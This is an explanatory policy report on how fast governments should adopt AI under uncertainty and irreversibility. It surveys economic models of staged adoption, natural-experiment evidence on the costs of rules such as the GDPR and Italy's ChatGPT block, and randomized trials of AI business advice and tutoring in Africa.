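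Suppose a government can introduce an AI system over two periods. Full use yields benefits of 10 per period. With probability 0.2 the system is harmful, in which case full use also causes damage of 40 per period, for a net loss of 30. One period of full use is therefore worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 on average.

In the first period the government can choose full use, a pilot with 10% of users, or waiting. The pilot has a tenth of the benefits and a tenth of the damage. Assume for now that the pilot is large enough to reveal any harm, and that time alone would reveal it too. The government then knows whether the system is safe before the second period, and adopts it in full only if it is. The second period is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average.

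If the government can stop using a harmful system, it loses nothing more in the second period. If it can't, the system stays in use at the same scale, and the government loses another 0.2 × 30 = 6 on average after full use, or 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 after a pilot.

| First period | Use can be stopped | Use cannot be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Full use | 2 + 8 = 10 | 2 + 8 − 6 = 4 |
| 10% pilot | 0.2 + 8 = 8.2 | 0.2 + 8 − 0.6 = 7.6 |
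| Waiting, if time reveals the harm | 0 + 8 = 8 | 0 + 8 = 8 |
| Waiting, if only use reveals the harm | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

Full use is the best choice if the government can stop it later. If it can't, the value of full use falls from 10 to 4 and waiting is best, even though the system is no more dangerous. This illustrates the argument from irreversibility, which holds that a decision nobody can undo should meet a higher standard because it removes the chance to act on what people learn later.

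The last row of the table assumes that time does not reveal the harm. A government that waits then knows no more in the second period than in the first, so it can only adopt at the original average value of 2. If use cannot be stopped, the pilot now has the highest value, 7.6.

### When time reveals the danger

The best-known model of learning by waiting comes from *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman. The modeled economy has many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. There is some chance that the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a "disaster". Sectors that use it then suffer damage, and some of them cannot switch back. The damage grows in proportion to the technology's abilities, since a language model that writes better prose can also write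 more convincing disinformation.

If a disaster is coming, its date is unknown, and it does not come to light any sooner when more sectors adopt the technology. Each year without a disaster therefore slightly lowers the planner's belief that one is coming, however many sectors have adopted. In one illustration, the planner starts with a 20% belief in a disaster that would take 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, that belief falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

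A sector should switch when its gain this year exceeds the loss it risks this year. That expected loss is the product of four quantities:

- the current belief that a disaster is coming
- the yearly rate at which it would arrive
- the chance that the sector could not switch back
- the cost of being stuck, which includes the lost output of the old technology and all future damage, net of what the new technology produces

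Sectors where the technology could do little damage pass this test first. Others follow as disaster comes to seem less likely and the technology improves. Optimal adoption is therefore gradual, and it tends to start slowly and then accelerate. Once the probability of disaster is small, each halving of it roughly doubles the damage the planner can tolerate, so many more sectors can adopt the technology.

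Acemoglu and Lensman find that a technology that improves faster should sometimes be adopted more slowly. In their example, the old technology grows by 2% a year, and potential damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

Faster growth calls for slower adoption overall because the damage grows along with the technology, while the planner discounts the future at 4% a year. At 2.6% growth, permanent damage has a present value of about 71 times its first-year amount (1 ÷ 0.014), and at 3.8% it is 500 times (1 ÷ 0.002). A short delay also loses less when growth is fast, because most of the benefits lie far in the future and will still be there afterward. With the paper's numbers, its formula gives an earlier start for the faster technology, whose first sectors switch after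 about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower one. But by year 30 the faster technology has reached only 14% of sectors, compared with 29% for the slower one.

This result holds only when the damage in a sector would exceed what the new technology produces there. If the damage would be smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth calls for faster adoption, although a gradual path is still best. The result also depends on the discount rate. At 6% instead of 4%, the same formula gives full adoption after about 24 years for the faster technology and 31 for the slower one, which reverses the order. Poorer countries often use higher discount rates than rich ones when they appraise public projects, which is a good reason not to treat 40 or 60 years as a timetable for them.

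In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. A social media company, for example, can profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy, so its sector may adopt first when it should adopt last. A uniform tax on use slows adoption in every sector but cannot correct the order, which requires a measure aimed at particular sectors, such as a temporary ban in the most dangerous ones. Combining the tax and the ban works better than either alone. Acemoglu and Lensman call the ban a regulatory sandbox, though the term usually means a supervised trial.

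### When only use reveals it

Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto reached a different answer by changing the assumption about learning. In his model, from *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), people discover harm only through use, and the chance of discovering it equals the share of the population using the technology. If a tenth of the population uses a harmful system, there is a 10% chance that anyone discovers the harm.

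When people can stop using a technology, early use brings both benefits and information, so the need to learn is a reason to adopt it sooner. It can even justify starting at an expected loss. In the worked example, a government that could not learn would refuse the system once the probability of harm exceeded 25%. If full use in the first period revealed whether the system was harmful, it would be worth starting at any probability up to 40%.

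When people cannot stop using a technology once they adopt it, the need to learn more about it can justify either slower or faster adoption. An optimistic government, which would adopt the technology based on what it knows today, should hold back somewhat in case it discovers that it was wrong. A pessimistic government that would otherwise refuse may do well to start on a small scale, because its pessimism could also be wrong.

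This assumption also makes small pilots much less useful. If a 10% pilot in the worked example has only a 10% chance of revealing harm, the government will usually go on to full use of a harmful system. The pilot's value under irreversible use is then 0.2 + 8 − 0.2 × (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 30) = 2.74, down from 7.6. The best starting scale is two-thirds of all users, which is worth about 4.7.

How much a pilot reveals depends on the type of harm. A modest trial will detect a system that often recommends the wrong dose of a drug, and Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for medicines and building materials. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Chatbots make it harder to assess students and could reduce their motivation, but over several years they might also provide personal tuition that students never had. A laboratory test can't measure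 the balance of these effects, and a trial in three schools may not show it either.

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, written for general readers, Gans (2024) recommended running more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, instead of pausing. That advice makes most sense if small experiments reveal more than his model assumes.

Gans also found that protection against harm can weaken the case for adopting quickly. If a government invests in cyber defences or in help for displaced workers, a harmful system does less damage. When use is reversible, finding out early whether the system is harmful is then less valuable.

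### Speed limits and staged release

Real governments learn in both ways at once, and usually know less than the companies they regulate. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both features. In the model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The regulator doesn't know how the company learns about risks, or how much more risk the company is willing to take than the public would accept.

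Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the scale of the technology that the regulator resets in each period as evidence comes in. The company can choose any scale up to the cap without paying anything, but it can't exceed the cap. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose itself, given only what it knows. For example, a ministry might limit an AI tutor to 5% of schools in the first year and raise the limit to 20% in the second if exam results don't fall.

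Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule has the best possible worst case. However the company learns, the public does at least as well on average as if the regulator had controlled the technology. The company is more willing to take risks than the public, so if it stays below the cap, it has probably learned something that would make the public cautious too. They also prove that, among rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one that the regulator never has a reason to abandon halfway. Companies have less reason to bet that the rule will collapse if they can see that the regulator will want to keep it.

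The guarantee covers only average outcomes, so it does not rule out a disaster. It also requires the company to gain when the public gains and lose when the public loses, though not necessarily by the same amount. A platform that profits from harmful disinformation does not meet this condition. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also think the 2023 call by public figures to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight.

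Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a simpler, two-stage scheme. The regulator first allows full release if the uncertainty about harm to others is small, and otherwise restricts the system to a limited group of test users. It then looks at the results and either approves the system for everyone or has it withdrawn. The test group should be larger when the information from testing is worth more, and smaller when each extra user adds more expected harm.

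A tax on harm would work if developers and regulators agreed about the risks, but Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic. A developer who expects little damage expects to pay little tax, and so releases too much. The regulator could instead tax the damage it expects, but it would have to charge optimists more, which would give developers a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. A cap on users works even if the regulator does not know what the developer believes, and even if the damage would exceed what the developer could pay.

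Companies sometimes limit releases voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic, which restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks. But in their economic model, an unregulated developer tests on more people than is best for the public because it ignores most of the harm to others.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that a test is of no use when a release is irreversible, so the regulator should either allow the system or forbid it. In the worked example, a pilot can be the best choice even when use is irreversible, because the two models represent irreversibility differently. Guerreiro and colleagues give the second period no weight, so nothing learned in a test can affect a later decision. In the example, 90% of potential users have yet to start when the pilot ends, and the government can still protect them. This is closer to how a ministry introduces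 software, one region at a time.

### What a developing economy can learn from others

None of these economists modelled a poorer country deciding whether to adopt a system that richer countries already use, so any conclusion about such a country is an inference from their models.

A late adopter has the advantage of watching what happens to earlier ones. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users. Some faults are also the same everywhere, so if a system invents court cases or leaks what people type into it, lawyers and journalists in the countries that use it first will probably find out. For such harms, waiting is worth 8 in the worked example and is the best choice if use cannot be stopped.

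Other harms depend on the local language or local institutions. Medical advice may be bad only in Hausa, and a credit model trained on payslips may misjudge market traders whose customers pay in cash. Years of use in California would reveal neither fault, so waiting is worth only 2, while a pilot that reveals the harm is worth 7.6 even if use cannot be stopped. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, a company similarly learns how the technology works in its own organisation by running a pilot but not by waiting.

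Most systems will carry both kinds of risk. Suppose the total probability of harm is still 0.2, but half of it is common to all countries and half is local. Waiting then reveals only the common half and is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 5, while the pilot is still worth 7.6. With these numbers, the pilot beats waiting whenever more than about a fifteenth of the risk is local, so a country would need to be very sure that its circumstances were ordinary before relying on other countries' experience.

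All of this assumes that someone looks for the harm during the pilot and finds it. If the risk is entirely local and use is irreversible, a pilot with less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the harm is worth less than immediate full use, because it would mostly delay the same mistake. A ministry with few specialists will have more trouble finding staff to monitor a pilot than software to run it.

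Neighbouring countries can share this work. Nigeria and Niger, which both have many Hausa speakers, could together test a system that gives health advice, though each would still have to check that the advice suited its own clinics.

The models leave out who bears the risk of a pilot. They add up gains and losses across society, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the government can use payments to achieve any distribution it wants. But a poor country may have no practical way to compensate a patient harmed by a test system. A foreign company might also run its pilot where regulators are weakest and use the lessons mainly in richer markets. The pilot could then greatly benefit the world as a whole while leaving the people who took part worse off.

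### Unknown probabilities and many governments

The models show which quantities matter, but nobody has measured those quantities well. In the worked example, where use is irreversible and harm becomes apparent with time, the ranking reverses when the probability of harm is one in seven. At a 20% chance of harm, waiting is worth 8 and full use 4. At 10%, full use is worth 12, the pilot 9.3 and waiting 9. No regulator can reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk in a new kind of system. Acemoglu and Lensman's own 20% is a reasonable placeholder rather than a measurement. They started from a survey in which the median AI expert put existential risk at about 10%, and doubled that figure to allow for lesser misuse.

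Waiting also helps only if people use the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) models a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe from a leading AI laboratory below a ceiling and to delay no advance by more than 12 months. Using judgments by the AI Futures Project, Li Gan calculates that safety research would have to cut the danger of the final model by a factor of about 57. That would take at least 17 months with all of the laboratory's compute, and at most 30 months are available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as those judgments imply, no policy can keep both promises.

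Li Gan considers a laboratory that does safety research first and development afterwards. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for the laboratory to be sure of keeping both promises, this plan lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. But the 75% is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, and nobody knows how productive safety research is.

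Harm from AI can also cross borders. In the worked example, a country that stays out avoids the damage, but staying out would not protect it from a cyberattack that someone abroad carried out with AI. If the damage of 40 came whatever the country did, it would lose 10 a period by staying out and prevent nothing. Every government could reason this way and adopt at once, even if all of them would be better off waiting together.

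Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that companies in a large enough market also race to build human-level AI even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Bueno de Mesquita, quoted in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, suggests that companies may support common rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. That would help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI supported a pause only if their competitors stopped too.

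Separate governments can also experiment too little. If each can learn from the others, each has a reason to let another go first. A single planner would assign a pilot to one country and compensate it for the risk. Governments would have to negotiate this arrangement, and neighbours that share a language might all wait for one another.

A country that is behind in developing a dangerous technology could in principle agree not to pursue it in return for the leader's other discoveries. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses such a pact and shows that under some conditions neither side has a reason to break it. But most developing economies have no frontier AI programme to give up, so they could offer little in return.

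In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner has to be most careful in the early years, before anyone knows whether a disaster is coming. Chatham House, a London think tank, doubts that governments will coordinate on AI at all until a crisis makes inaction too damaging. If Chatham House is right, no one will be acting as the planner in those early years.

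## Natural experiments on the costs and benefits of rules

Economists who model the pace of adoption have to assume how much a rule costs and how much harm it prevents. Researchers can sometimes use natural experiments to estimate these amounts instead, judging what would have happened without the rule from people or firms it did not cover.

Suppose investors fund 100 AI start-ups a year in each of two countries. One country passes a strict law, and its total falls to 90 while the other's rises to 110. If the two countries would otherwise have grown equally, the first would also have reached 110, so the best estimate of the loss from the law is 20 start-ups a year, rather than the 10 found by comparing that country's totals before and after. Economists call this comparison of the two countries' changes difference-in-differences.

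The estimate is reliable only if the law did not affect the second country. Some founders may have moved there to escape the law. The method would count each of them twice, once as a start-up the first country lost and again as part of the growth it supposedly missed. If the law discouraged founders in both countries, the method would miss part of the damage. Both problems arise in research on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018.

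### Apps after the GDPR

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%.

Janßen and colleagues could not find a good comparison group. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared. For developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan, the share ranged from 38% to 50%. A difference-in-differences estimate based on these countries would be close to zero. The researchers conclude that the GDPR affected apps everywhere, partly because it covers any firm that handles EU residents' data, but something else may have affected the whole market instead.

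There is good reason to blame the GDPR for many of the app exits. Exits jumped in the quarter when it took effect. Within one quarter, 30% of apps that asked for privacy-sensitive permissions had gone, compared with 16% of those that asked for none. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements.

The estimate for new apps is less certain because it compares the market only with its own past. Google's policies cannot fully explain the fall, because new apps also became rarer in Apple's store, but the app market may have been maturing anyway. Only one in eleven of the German developers surveyed had decided against launching an app they had developed, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of almost half, though the survey could not reach developers who had already given up.

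The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3% of usage, so most of the loss to users would come from apps that nobody launched. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, which suggests that the GDPR kept out future successes as well as failures. Janßen and colleagues project that consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, would eventually be 32% lower. Their model assumes that new apps stay scarce and that the missing ones are a random selection.

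Privacy improved a little. The share of new apps that asked for sensitive permissions fell from about 50% to 44%, a drop of about two percentage points after allowing for an earlier downward trend.

### Venture capital

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared investment in young European technology companies with investment in similar companies in the United States and the rest of the world. In the published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, they found that European companies made fewer deals and raised less money after the GDPR took effect. The effects were strongest for companies that were new, worked with data or sold to consumers. Data Catalyst, which helped to fund the research, reported in a PR Newswire press release that monthly deals fell by 26% and the average amount raised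 per deal by 34%.

Some of this money may have moved to the United States. An investor who backed an American start-up instead of a German one would have lowered the European total and raised the American total, widening the gap between them by twice the European loss.

Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, later examined which investors had reduced their investments. US investors put 13% less into EU deals, or about $1.6 billion a year, according to NBER's summary, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*. EU investors did not significantly reduce their investments. The US decline became smaller over time, so a study that ended in 2019 would have covered the period when it was largest.

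Estimates based on sums of money are also fragile because a few deals can dominate them. According to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), very large deals make up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide. Counting deals is usually safer, though it gives a tiny investment the same weight as a huge one.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. It lifted the block about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Programmers in Italy lost official access overnight while those in nearby countries kept it, which made the block an unusually clean natural experiment. Several researchers have studied it using records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and their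 results conflict.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares about 1,800 GitHub users in Italy, which blocked ChatGPT, with 6,400 in Austria and France, which did not. In the first two working days of the block, Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely to release a finished version of their software. But only about 2.4% of users released anything on a normal day, the effect disappeared after those two days, and broader measures of output did not clearly change.

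A year later the same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They now had data on more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and covered four working days on either side of the block. This time they found that the block briefly helped less experienced programmers, who were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days. Experienced programmers did slightly less of their routine work, such as fixing bugs. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT made many coding errors at the time and that beginners had trouble spotting them.

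Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the whole block. Output in Italy fell by 6.4% relative to the other two countries, and beginners lost the most. The Italians' use of new programming languages also fell by 8.4%. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to judge a tool's effect on work that goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. That is a fair objection, but a longer period also includes more holidays and other events that can differ between countries. The block probably reduced output modestly over the month, but it is unclear which users were most affected.

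Many Italians apparently looked for a way round the block. On the first working day, Google searches in Italy about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point index. Over that week, about a tenth more people than expected used hard-to-block connections to Tor, an anonymity network. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout. The studies therefore measured a partial loss of access, and a complete loss might have done more harm.

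These results are out of date. In early 2023, ChatGPT helped with short pieces of code, while current agents can often finish a day's work. A programmer who lost access today would have more to lose, but would also have many more alternatives.

### The AI Act and late launches

The EU's AI Act will not impose its main duties on high-risk systems until December 2027, so researchers can so far measure only how people reacted to the prospect of those duties. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) compared approvals of medical devices that use AI before and after the EU announced the act, and found no significant change in the EU. This is evidence against the prediction that the announcement alone would keep medical AI out of Europe, but it does not show what compliance will cost.

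*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026) is an event study, which looks for unusual movements in share prices when news breaks. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, shares did better in companies that had a large EU presence and were hiring AI staff quickly. Investors apparently expected experience with European regulators to become more valuable. This advantage for established companies does not necessarily benefit Europe, since it can make it harder for newcomers to compete.

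The evidence on delayed products is more direct. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, examines 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in Britain. GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law, but found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. These judgments are tentative because they rely on public sources, and a company may prefer to blame a regulator for a delay that has several causes.

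Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, so the difference between them probably comes more from how authorities apply those laws. GovAI points to the EU's stricter enforcement and its slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. Delays have become less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market.

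Most of the documented waits are short. Europeans got Meta's Threads app five months after Americans and OpenAI's Sora video model about two months after, according to Euronews (2025). Vera Jourová, the EU commissioner who led work on the GDPR, defended such delays in an article by CEPA, saying that Europe wanted to be sure innovations would benefit people. A two-month wait for a video generator does most people very little harm, but a wait that long for a better tool for detecting cancer could lead to deaths.

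Some products have no European launch date. In June 2026 Apple announced that its new Siri AI would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software update, though it would come to Macs there. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, and says regulators rejected its proposals for supporting rival assistants safely. This is only Apple's account of the dispute, and withholding a popular product also puts pressure on the regulators.

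California's law on frontier AI has applied only since January 2026, so any estimate of its effects would rest on less than a year of data.

### When supervision attracts money

Rules can also increase investment. More than fifty countries have created regulatory sandboxes for financial firms, starting with Britain. The British sandbox began in stages, and Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, used the resulting differences in when firms entered to study its effects. After entering, firms raised 15% more capital and were 50% more likely to raise any. They were also more likely to survive and filed more patents.

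Regulators choose which firms to admit, and they presumably prefer promising ones. Comparing early entrants with later ones reduces this selection bias because the regulator approved both. Some bias remains, since a firm may apply just when it is ready to grow, and investors might have funded it then anyway.

The sandbox could also have helped its members by drawing investment away from other firms, if investors treated admission as a seal of approval. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) provides some evidence against this, since it found that the British scheme had positive spillovers.

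These results support the claim that contact with a regulator can help a young firm raise capital. They give weaker support to the claim that strict rules promote adoption, because a sandbox relaxes some rules as well as adding supervision. Capital raised also does not measure whether the firms treated their customers well, so an AI sandbox that attracted investors to a faulty lending model would count as a success.

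### Why prevented harm is hard to count

The harm a rule prevents is hard to measure because data leaks that never happen leave no record, unlike investment deals or apps leaving a store. Researchers can estimate prevented harm by comparing how often the harm occurs with and without the rule, but this works best for common harms such as fraud or wrong diagnoses. The gravest risks of AI involve rare events, so a rule could be well worth having even if it made no visible difference for years.

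Suppose a rule cuts the yearly chance of a disastrous failure from 2% to 1%, and such a failure would cost €10 billion. The rule is then worth €100 million a year on average. Suppose also that one country adopts it, an otherwise identical country does not, and researchers compare the two after ten years. There is a 74% chance that neither country will have had a disaster (0.99¹⁰ × 0.98¹⁰), in which case the researchers would record the cost of compliance but no benefit.

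Even common harms are difficult to count if the rule changes how people report them. A law that makes companies disclose incidents will probably raise the number on record, so a successful law can look like a failure. The harm may also be hard to value. Janßen and colleagues note that the GDPR may improve privacy in valuable ways that users do not appreciate, which their measure of consumer surplus would miss. The Italian studies likewise estimate what programmers lost during the block, but not the value of any privacy protection the authority obtained.

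Timing adds to the imbalance because firms pay for compliance when a rule takes effect, while benefits can build up over years, so early studies find mostly costs. Funding may add to it too, since companies that pay for compliance have a strong interest in research on what it costs, and the people a rule protects rarely know that it protects them.

But the costs of rules can also be invisible. Janßen and colleagues needed a model to value the apps that developers never wrote, because nobody can list them. If a patient dies while an effective system awaits approval, records will seldom attribute the death to the delay. Regulators can expect a public inquiry if they approve a dangerous product, but may never hear about the harm done by delaying a good one. This uneven visibility therefore makes published research seem less favourable to rules than it should, but it can also make officials too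 cautious.

### What carries over to developing economies

Most of these estimates come from Europe, where regulators are relatively well funded, venture capital is available and companies are eager to sell. The closest they come to covering a developing economy is the group of Indian developers in the study by Janßen and colleagues. If the GDPR did cause apps to disappear worldwide, Indian developers lost products because of a European law. Otherwise, the estimate for Europe is also too high.

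The research on investors gives a clearer warning to countries whose start-ups depend on foreign funds. When American investors pulled back after the GDPR, European start-ups could still turn to European ones, but a start-up in Nairobi may have no local alternative. A Kenyan or Vietnamese law would not necessarily deter investors as the GDPR did, but it would do more damage if it did. The current version of the transatlantic study (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also finds that Americans less often led groups of investors in EU companies after the GDPR. The lead investor usually checks the company and organises the round, so a founder who loses one can lose that help as well as the money.

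Market size matters for products too. CEPA expects most companies to accept EU rules because the European market is too lucrative to ignore, but a supplier that waited five months to meet those rules might never bother to meet Ghana's. Ghana could reduce this risk by adopting requirements that suppliers already meet elsewhere, since a company that has documented its system for Europe can send Ghana the same file at little cost. Ghana would still need its own tests for local faults. The difference between Britain and the EU suggests that explaining early on how existing law applies to AI would be another inexpensive step.

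Weak enforcement would reduce a rule's costs and benefits unevenly, because careful firms tend to comply anyway, while the careless ones it was meant for may ignore it. Access to workarounds is also uneven. A programmer in Milan could easily get a VPN, but a student on a prepaid phone plan may not be able to afford the extra data. A block like Italy's might therefore leave well-off users connected and cut off everyone else.

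In the survey of German app developers, 85% complained of administrative burdens and 36% said they did not know the details of the GDPR. Such problems are probably worse in poorer countries, where firms are often smaller.

A country could also lose access to AI without having any rules of its own. The American export controls on Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone to be sure of complying (GlobalCapital, *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions*). GovAI thinks that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation. A developing economy that abolished all its guardrails to attract suppliers could still lose access because of a decision by the American government.

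Developing economies could produce better evidence of their own. Vietnam, for example, has staggered its deadlines for existing AI systems, so between March and September 2027 researchers could compare systems already under the new rules with those in health, education and finance that are not yet. Because hospitals and banks differ from other users, the comparison would work only if someone had tracked errors and complaints in both groups beforehand. That tracking would have to start within about three months.

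## Trials of AI in poorer countries and tests of safeguards in their languages

Randomised trials in African businesses, schools and clinics give some idea of what people there would lose if a rule delayed an AI tool. The trials used models from 2023 to 2025, and current ones are much more capable. Findings about how people use AI advice will therefore probably stay relevant longer than findings about how good the advice is.

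### Business advice in Kenya

Few small firms in poor countries can afford a consultant, but a chatbot costs very little. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot could help such firms. Of 640 Kenyan business owners, half got an adviser that ran on GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp, and half got a standard business guide. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year, so the sample does not represent Kenya's least educated traders.

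The owners reported their revenue and profits in repeated surveys. On average, those with the adviser did 0.05 standard deviations better (a standard deviation measures how widely results vary between people). The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from −0.06 to 0.16, so the true effect could easily have been zero.

The researchers had planned to look separately at owners who were doing well before the trial and those who were not. With the adviser, the weaker half did 0.09 standard deviations worse, a loss of nearly 10% in revenue or profits. The stronger half did 0.19 better, a gain of about 15%, although this could be due to chance. The overall result was the average of the two, 0.05, and an evaluator who looked only at that figure would have missed the harm to the weaker half.

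A total can mislead in the same way. If one owner earns 40,000 shillings a month and gains 15%, while another earns 5,000 and loses 10%, their combined monthly income rises by 5,500 shillings even though the poorer owner loses 500. That result would please a ministry that wanted growth but not one that wanted inclusiveness.

Otis and colleagues first thought that the weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems. They dropped this explanation in the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, after finding that both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice but acted on different parts of it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* gives examples. Weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions to cut prices and advertise more, which often raised costs or reduced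 margins without bringing in enough new business. Stronger owners chose ideas that suited their situation, such as selling cold drinks to people waiting at a car wash.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If hard questions were the problem, the developer could restrict the topics. If the problem was choosing among suggestions, owners need help choosing, or a tool that has enough information about their business to leave out the bad ones. A more capable model might be able to filter suggestions this way, but only if the owner gives it the relevant facts.

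### Tutoring in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

The results in schools are better. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) studied an after-school English programme in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Students aged about 15 worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, while a teacher supervised. They could attend two 90-minute sessions a week for six weeks. Of the students who volunteered, the researchers assigned 657 to the programme by lottery and left 671 to their normal classes.

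Students in the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test, which covered English, AI and digital skills. On English alone, the main purpose of the programme, the gain was about 0.23 standard deviations. That would move a student from the middle of a group of 100, ranked by English score, past about nine others.

De Simone and colleagues equate the gains from six weeks with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. *Five recent AI tutoring studies* explains that a school year in low- and middle-income countries typically raises literacy by only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, so the comparison reflects how little students learn in a normal year as much as the chatbot's effect. Dividing 0.31 by those figures gives roughly the claimed range, while the English gain alone gives 1.1 to 1.5 years.

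The trial also has two weaknesses. The control group got no extra lessons, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from up to 18 additional hours of supervised study. Also, only 64% of students in the programme and 50% of the control group took the final test. The effect stayed positive when the researchers recalculated it under cautious assumptions about who had dropped out, but it fell by half, to 0.16, when they left out the largest school. San Martin and Sajid (2025), who checked the paper for the World Bank, reproduced every table and figure, which rules out mistakes in the calculations but does not solve the problem of missing students.

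A 2026 trial in Sierra Leone made a fairer comparison. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Fab AI randomly divided 48 maths classes, with 1,763 students, into two groups. For eight weeks, half the classes used Gemini in about half of their maths lessons, and the rest had their usual lessons. Teachers in both groups received the same training. Nobody attended extra sessions after school, so extra teaching time is less likely to explain the result.

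Students in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The estimate is imprecise because the trial had only 48 classes, and the true effect could be anywhere from a move to the 51st percentile to one to the 69th. Google was testing its own product, but it published its plan beforehand and hired an outside firm to write and administer the tests. Dropout was low. The AEA RCT Registry, where researchers record their trials, lists 1,637 students at the final test and no link between dropping out and a student's group.

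In both countries, students who started out ahead gained more. In Sierra Leone, the effect grew by 0.195 for every standard deviation of prior skill in maths, which implies a gain of about 0.45 for a student one standard deviation above average and only about 0.06 for a student one below. In Nigeria, better-off students also gained more, perhaps because some of the poorer ones had hardly used a computer before. Unlike the Kenyan business owners, weaker students don't seem to have lost anything, but the gap between students widened. Ghahramani (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, acknowledges this and says that tools should give the most help to the students who need it most. Google suspects that low motivation and weak reading and digital skills hold weaker students back. Reading seems especially likely, since a chatbot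 that teaches through text is hard to use for someone who reads poorly.

If a government delays approving a tutor, students who leave school in the meantime miss these gains. But the trials lasted only six and eight weeks, and De Simone and colleagues cite research in Türkiye which found that AI can harm long-term learning if students rely on it too heavily. The Sierra Leone programme tried to prevent this by using a version of Gemini that mostly responded with guiding questions and gave direct solutions in only about 2% of its messages.

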